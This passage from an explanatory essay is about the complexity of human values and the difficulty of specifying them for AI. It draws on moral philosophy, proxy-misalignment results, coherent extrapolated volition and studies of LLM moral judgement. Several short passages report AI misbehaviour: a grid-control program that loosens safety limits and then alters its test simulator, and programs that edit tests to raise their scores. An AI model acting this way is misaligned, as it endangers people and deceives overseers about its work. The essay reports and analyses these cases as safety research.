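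Suppose a moral theory takes 100 bits to state and conflicts with 20 judgements that people are sure of, while a rival takes 160 bits and agrees with all of them. The simplicity prior favours the shorter theory by 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) to 1. If each judgement has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, then each favours the rival by 9 to 1. Together they favour it by 9²⁰ (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹) to 1, so the rival is about ten times as probable. If each judgement has only an 80% chance of being right, together they favour the rival by 4²⁰ to 1, and the shorter theory is about a million times as probable.

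The result therefore depends heavily on how reliable the judgements are. Philosophers can check a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, whereas a physicist can check a thermometer against other kinds of instrument. Twenty judgements that come from the same upbringing may share a single error, which would make them much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

It is also unclear whether simpler moral theories should get a higher prior probability. If moral truths are independent of us, they may be as simple as the basic laws of physics, though the success of simple laws in physics is weak evidence about ethics. If goodness is a standard that evolution and culture built into human brains, a one-line theory is about as unlikely to capture it as a one-line description is to capture the liver. So people who reject moral theories because they are simple are usually relying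 on a view of goodness like Yudkowsky's.

Some philosophers expect something in between. Aristotle warned against seeking more exactness than the subject allows, and thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as a possible forefather of the view that morality has no exact principles. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) criticises Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's view that a wise person has absorbed a finite and manageable set of principles that covers all of morality. Their view is compatible with a long definition, because principles that a brain can manage might still fill a great many pages.

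### Games and knowledge

Perhaps the failure to define "good" shows very little, because few ordinary words have exact definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Tennis has something in common with baseball, and baseball with some board games, but he could find no defining feature that all games share. Philosophers long defined "knowledge" as true belief held for good reasons. In Russell's example, someone glances at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. She has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but she doesn't seem to know the time. Teachers can still tell whether a pupil knows her multiplication tables without an exact definition of "knowledge".

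Väyrynen argues that the same is true of "horse", "red" and "painful", and even of some technical terms in biology. Removing a gene may make no difference to how an animal develops, because other genes can perform the same function, while removing a few cells may be disastrous. The words biologists use for parts of the body may therefore match no pattern in the underlying genes and molecules. Nobody concludes that bones or pain are outside the natural world, and Väyrynen sees no reason to conclude this about goodness just because it lacks a definition.

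This is a convincing reply to anyone who argues from the lack of a definition alone. It does not address arguments that rely on more than that, such as Moore's claim about what we are asking when we ask whether pleasure is good. It also assumes that people use moral words competently. Tsu mentions experiments that some philosophers take to show that people instead have only a jumble of inconsistent tendencies to praise and blame.

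"Good" also differs from "game" in that people can't settle disagreements about it by adopting a definition. If a sports committee isn't sure whether competitive juggling is a game, it can adopt a rule. If a parliament passed a law that "good" means "profitable", its opponents would still ask whether to pursue profit, and the law would give them no reason to. Knowing how to use a word in familiar cases also isn't enough to apply it in cases unlike those in which people learned it, such as the galaxy full of identical contented minds.

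## What the difficulty implies for giving machines values

If goodness has no short definition, nobody can write it into a machine by hand. Several people who accept the complexity of value draw this conclusion and also warn that a machine pursuing an incomplete definition may sacrifice whatever the definition leaves out.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He imagines a device that brings about any outcome you specify, by whatever route. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it her photo and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

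A human rescuer could safely follow the same instruction, because it wouldn't occur to him to blow up the building. The danger comes from combining an incomplete goal with a search over every possible way to achieve it.

### A missing variable

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise this argument. In their example, a company that recommends videos wants to maximise the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the videos and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of these quantities can't exceed 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the company tells its program to maximise revenue plus engagement.

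Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, the other two start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Program's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the program does what the company hoped, and the total rises from 16 to 20. But the program's score can still go up, so it keeps taking attention away from diversity and well-being until they get none, and the company ends up worse off than when it started. A short test would have made the program look like a success.

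Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a neglected quantity can fall far enough, maximising the incomplete score eventually pushes the total below any level you name. The main condition is that gains in one quantity can't keep making up for losses in another. If extra revenue could always make up for the lost well-being, the result wouldn't hold.

One remedy they discuss is to tell the program to leave everything the goal doesn't mention as it was. With the numbers above, this prevents all the harm but also all the benefit, since revenue and engagement can rise only if something else falls. Another remedy is for people to keep changing the goal as they see the results. That works well here if they step in around the middle row, but it gives up on a definition that needs no further human judgement.

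### How much a safe goal would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits of information about people's values a fixed goal must contain before a very capable machine can safely pursue it. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If r is the proportion of outcomes that are safe, s is the chance of safety we insist on, and a is the chance that any given outcome is attainable, then

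bits ≥ (1/a) × [s log₂(s/r) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − r))]

The term in square brackets measures how much information it takes to do better than picking an outcome blindly. The factor 1/a is there because most outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to rank many alternatives correctly.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and we want safety at least half the time, the goal needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the length of a novel. Marklund and colleagues expect goals to need far more. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a program that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome completely takes much more information than finding a safe one. If one in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to find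 one. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The theorem also assumes that we can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. This is as doubtful as the similar assumption that human values are like a random string. Someone who learns that you don't want your mother burned can guess that you don't want your father burned either. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version in which similar outcomes share a value, but they still assume that the values of different clusters of similar outcomes are unrelated.

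Marklund and colleagues' example of how such a goal goes wrong is more persuasive than their numbers. A program runs the software for an electricity grid, and its goal is to have few outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the program loosens the safety limits. It would now fail the tests, so it alters the simulator. A program that acted at random would be too incompetent to do this much harm. They conclude that limiting a machine's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poor goal useful, as stopping at the middle row did for the video company.

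The argument covers goals learned from data as well as goals written in code. It doesn't cover machines judged by their actions instead of their results, such as a program trained to imitate what people do.

### Writing the goal or pointing to it

Someone who wants to write a formal goal has to define everything the earlier steps left open, including the agents, their preferences and their weights. Even small decisions involve a lot of undefined judgement. *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* gives the example of choosing whether to hold a birthday party indoors, outdoors or on the porch. Multiplying utilities by probabilities is easy, but decision theory takes the answers to the hard questions as given: what counts as rain, which of billions of possible arrangements to consider, and how much better a sunny porch is than a dry living room.

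Yudkowsky's alternative, coherent extrapolated volition, is to describe how to find the answer without stating it. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligent machine works out what living humans would want if they knew everything it knows, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. It then acts on whatever most of them would agree about. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but they would still disagree about pizza toppings, the machine prevents people from being turned into paperclips and does nothing about toppings.

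The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about the answer may agree about the method, as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it. It also allows for moral progress. If the ancient Greeks had instead told such a machine to maximise glorious deaths in battle, we would be stuck with their mistake.

But words like "knew more" need definitions too, and Arbital concedes that they seem "complicated and value-laden". Another summary, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds the condition that we "had grown up farther together", which is even harder to define. This is the problem of idealised preferences again, now applied to all of humanity. Arbital suggests building a machine that can learn what people mean and then explaining the proposal to it in words, so the indirect definition would depend on a learned one.

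The machine also needs a rule for combining people's wishes, and a plausible rule can go badly wrong. Suppose people bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. This fallback is called the disagreement point. Suppose also that one person in a hundred sincerely wants everyone else to suffer. If a good world is worth 1 to everyone else, an empty world 0, and a world run by such a person −100, the disagreement point is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for a promise not to torture them. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this and agrees that it is a decisive reason to reject that disagreement point.

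### Learning from examples and prose

Language models can learn moral words from enormous amounts of text, much as programs learn to recognise cats from pictures. Developers now describe the conduct they want in ordinary prose, in documents that some call constitutions. Marklund and colleagues mention one kind, meant to make a system helpful, harmless and honest. Such a document can use the word "honest" without defining it because the model has already learned how people use the word.

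Models match average human judgements closely in familiar cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. In later work, people judged GPT-4o's moral reasoning to be slightly better than an expert ethicist's.

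Larger models tend to do better on harder questions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations with human preferences about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. On average, a model ten times larger is about a fifth closer to human preferences. But size accounts for only about half the variation, and at this rate a model would have to be a thousand times larger to halve the remaining distance.

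Matching the average also hides disagreement about whose judgements to match. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with two international surveys, and on one of them no model matches the responses consistently well across all countries. A model can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), 867 people and five models judged an employee who kept quiet about wrongdoing or reported it in one of three ways. The models' moral judgements resembled people's, but the models attributed different motives to the employee.

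A trained model is exact enough to count as a formal definition. Its weights and a fixed question such as "How good is this, from −10 to 10?" make up a program that gives an answer in every case, but the program is extremely long. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, or nearly 5 million pages, though most of this concerns things other than morality.

The developer still has to choose the training texts, the question, and what to do when people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards also applies. The model can work around it only because people have written so much about which acts are mistakes and which are deliberate that the training texts contain the normative assumptions it needs.

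### A direction for good and bad

The learned concept may have a simple form inside the model, even though the model is huge. When a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) averaged these lists over 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad deeds, then subtracted the bad average from the good one. The difference is a direction, a single pattern of change that runs from bad to good. They then measured how far along this direction the 464 scenarios from the GPT-3.5 study lay, and these positions correlated with human ratings.

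They also asked models to rate 68 sentences about 17 deeds, such as donating a kidney and selling fake cancer medicine. In three models they examined closely, moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. High correlations were easier to reach because many of the deeds were obviously very good or very bad.

The same models confused moral goodness with other kinds. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a score of −3.77 for *grammar*, and one about paying for clean water 9.29. Its estimates of what an object in a sentence was worth had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with real prices. Mostly, moral goodness distorted the other ratings rather than the reverse. Large commercial models didn't confuse morals with grammar, though some did confuse morals with price. Cho and colleagues repaired the confusion by interfering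 with the moral direction, which shows that the direction affects what the models say.

Perhaps the simple thing inside a model is approval in general, not moral goodness. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) supports this with its finding that, in all 14 models studied, moral and other cases share a direction from "unacceptable" to "acceptable". Another direction represents the category "moral". Adding it makes a model more likely to say that something is a moral matter, but doesn't specifically affect how the model judges moral cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several separable directions for concepts such as care and fairness, which looks more like Frankena's list than a single property.

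These results are only weak evidence for Wentworth's view that different minds arrive at similar concepts, because the models learned from human writing. A direction is also a short definition only for someone who already has the 14-gigabyte model, since its numbers are meaningless without it.

### Knowing and caring

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models partly refute the older worry. He says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, expected two difficulties: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting a machine to care about that function. GPT-4 can already tell people which outcomes are good, in a form they can read and use, so Barnett concludes that the first problem is easier than MIRI thought. He doesn't claim that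 GPT-4 cares about human values.

A year later, he put the point more simply. Language models usually do what the user meant, whereas people used to imagine a machine that followed instructions so literally that it caused disasters, like the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* that floods the room when Mickey Mouse wants a cauldron filled.

In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying he had never thought a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. The complexity of value matters, he says, because it makes what we need the machine to *want* more complex. An earlier MIRI document that Barnett quotes illustrates the difference between understanding a goal and wanting it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

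Barnett is right that specifying values was once a problem in its own right. MIRI's researchers gave talks about it, and one researcher called the broom "pretty realistic". Yudkowsky is also right that a correct answer to a moral question is poor evidence of what a machine will do when it has a task to finish. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of programs that changed the tests for their own code to get better scores, though the programs could presumably have explained why this was cheating.

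How models behave still matters, despite the gap between knowing and acting. Barnett's evidence includes how GPT-4 responds to instructions as well as what it says about morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request, so researchers can sometimes find and change what guides its behavior. Whether that changes what the model wants depends on what "want" means, and no accepted definition settles the question.

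Barnett's function also does less than MIRI asked for. Arbital described the ideal as a function that takes a purely physical description of the universe and returns its value. Oesterheld tried to write such a function. Barnett's function, GPT-4, takes a description in words, in which someone has already labelled the people and events.

Such a function would also be less reliable when connected to a powerful search. Suppose it overrates one plan in a million. Someone who checks a thousand ordinary plans will probably see no errors. But a machine that searches a billion plans for the highest score will come across about a thousand overrated ones, and may well choose one because of the error. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. That level is a fair standard for an adviser, but a human judge would also make mistakes that a search this large could find.

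### Unfamiliar cases

Schröder and colleagues tested learned judgements on cases that only look familiar. In 30 of the 464 scenarios, they changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. People and models then rated both versions. Some of the average ratings are below, on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very right).

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
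|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour gets in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| The same, with an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| The same, to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| The same, before buying food for one's children | −0.32 | 3.81 |

The model apparently responded to the familiar wording rather than the changed meaning. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and newer ones may not make these particular mistakes. But a high correlation on well-known examples doesn't guarantee good judgement on new ones, and a machine that can reshape the world will produce many situations that nobody has written about.

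Wording wouldn't affect a formal definition's results, and people can study the definition before anyone uses it. A few hand calculations were enough to show that Oesterheld's formula gives an empty world one of the highest possible scores. Nobody can check a trained model's 14 gigabytes of weights this way. However, Oesterheld's formula would make the same mistake about every empty world. Physicists could trust their definition of temperature in strange cases because they had a theory that explained the familiar ones, but no such theory supports either a short formula for goodness or a trained model.

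One compromise is to use both and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Schröder and colleagues report that the creators of Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgements, recommend combining language models with explicit moral theories that people can read. Another compromise is for the machine to stop and ask when a case is unlike those it learned from, but it would first have to notice that the case was unusual. People disagreed widely about the mosquito, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings varied much less, so their spread gave little sign that anything was wrong.
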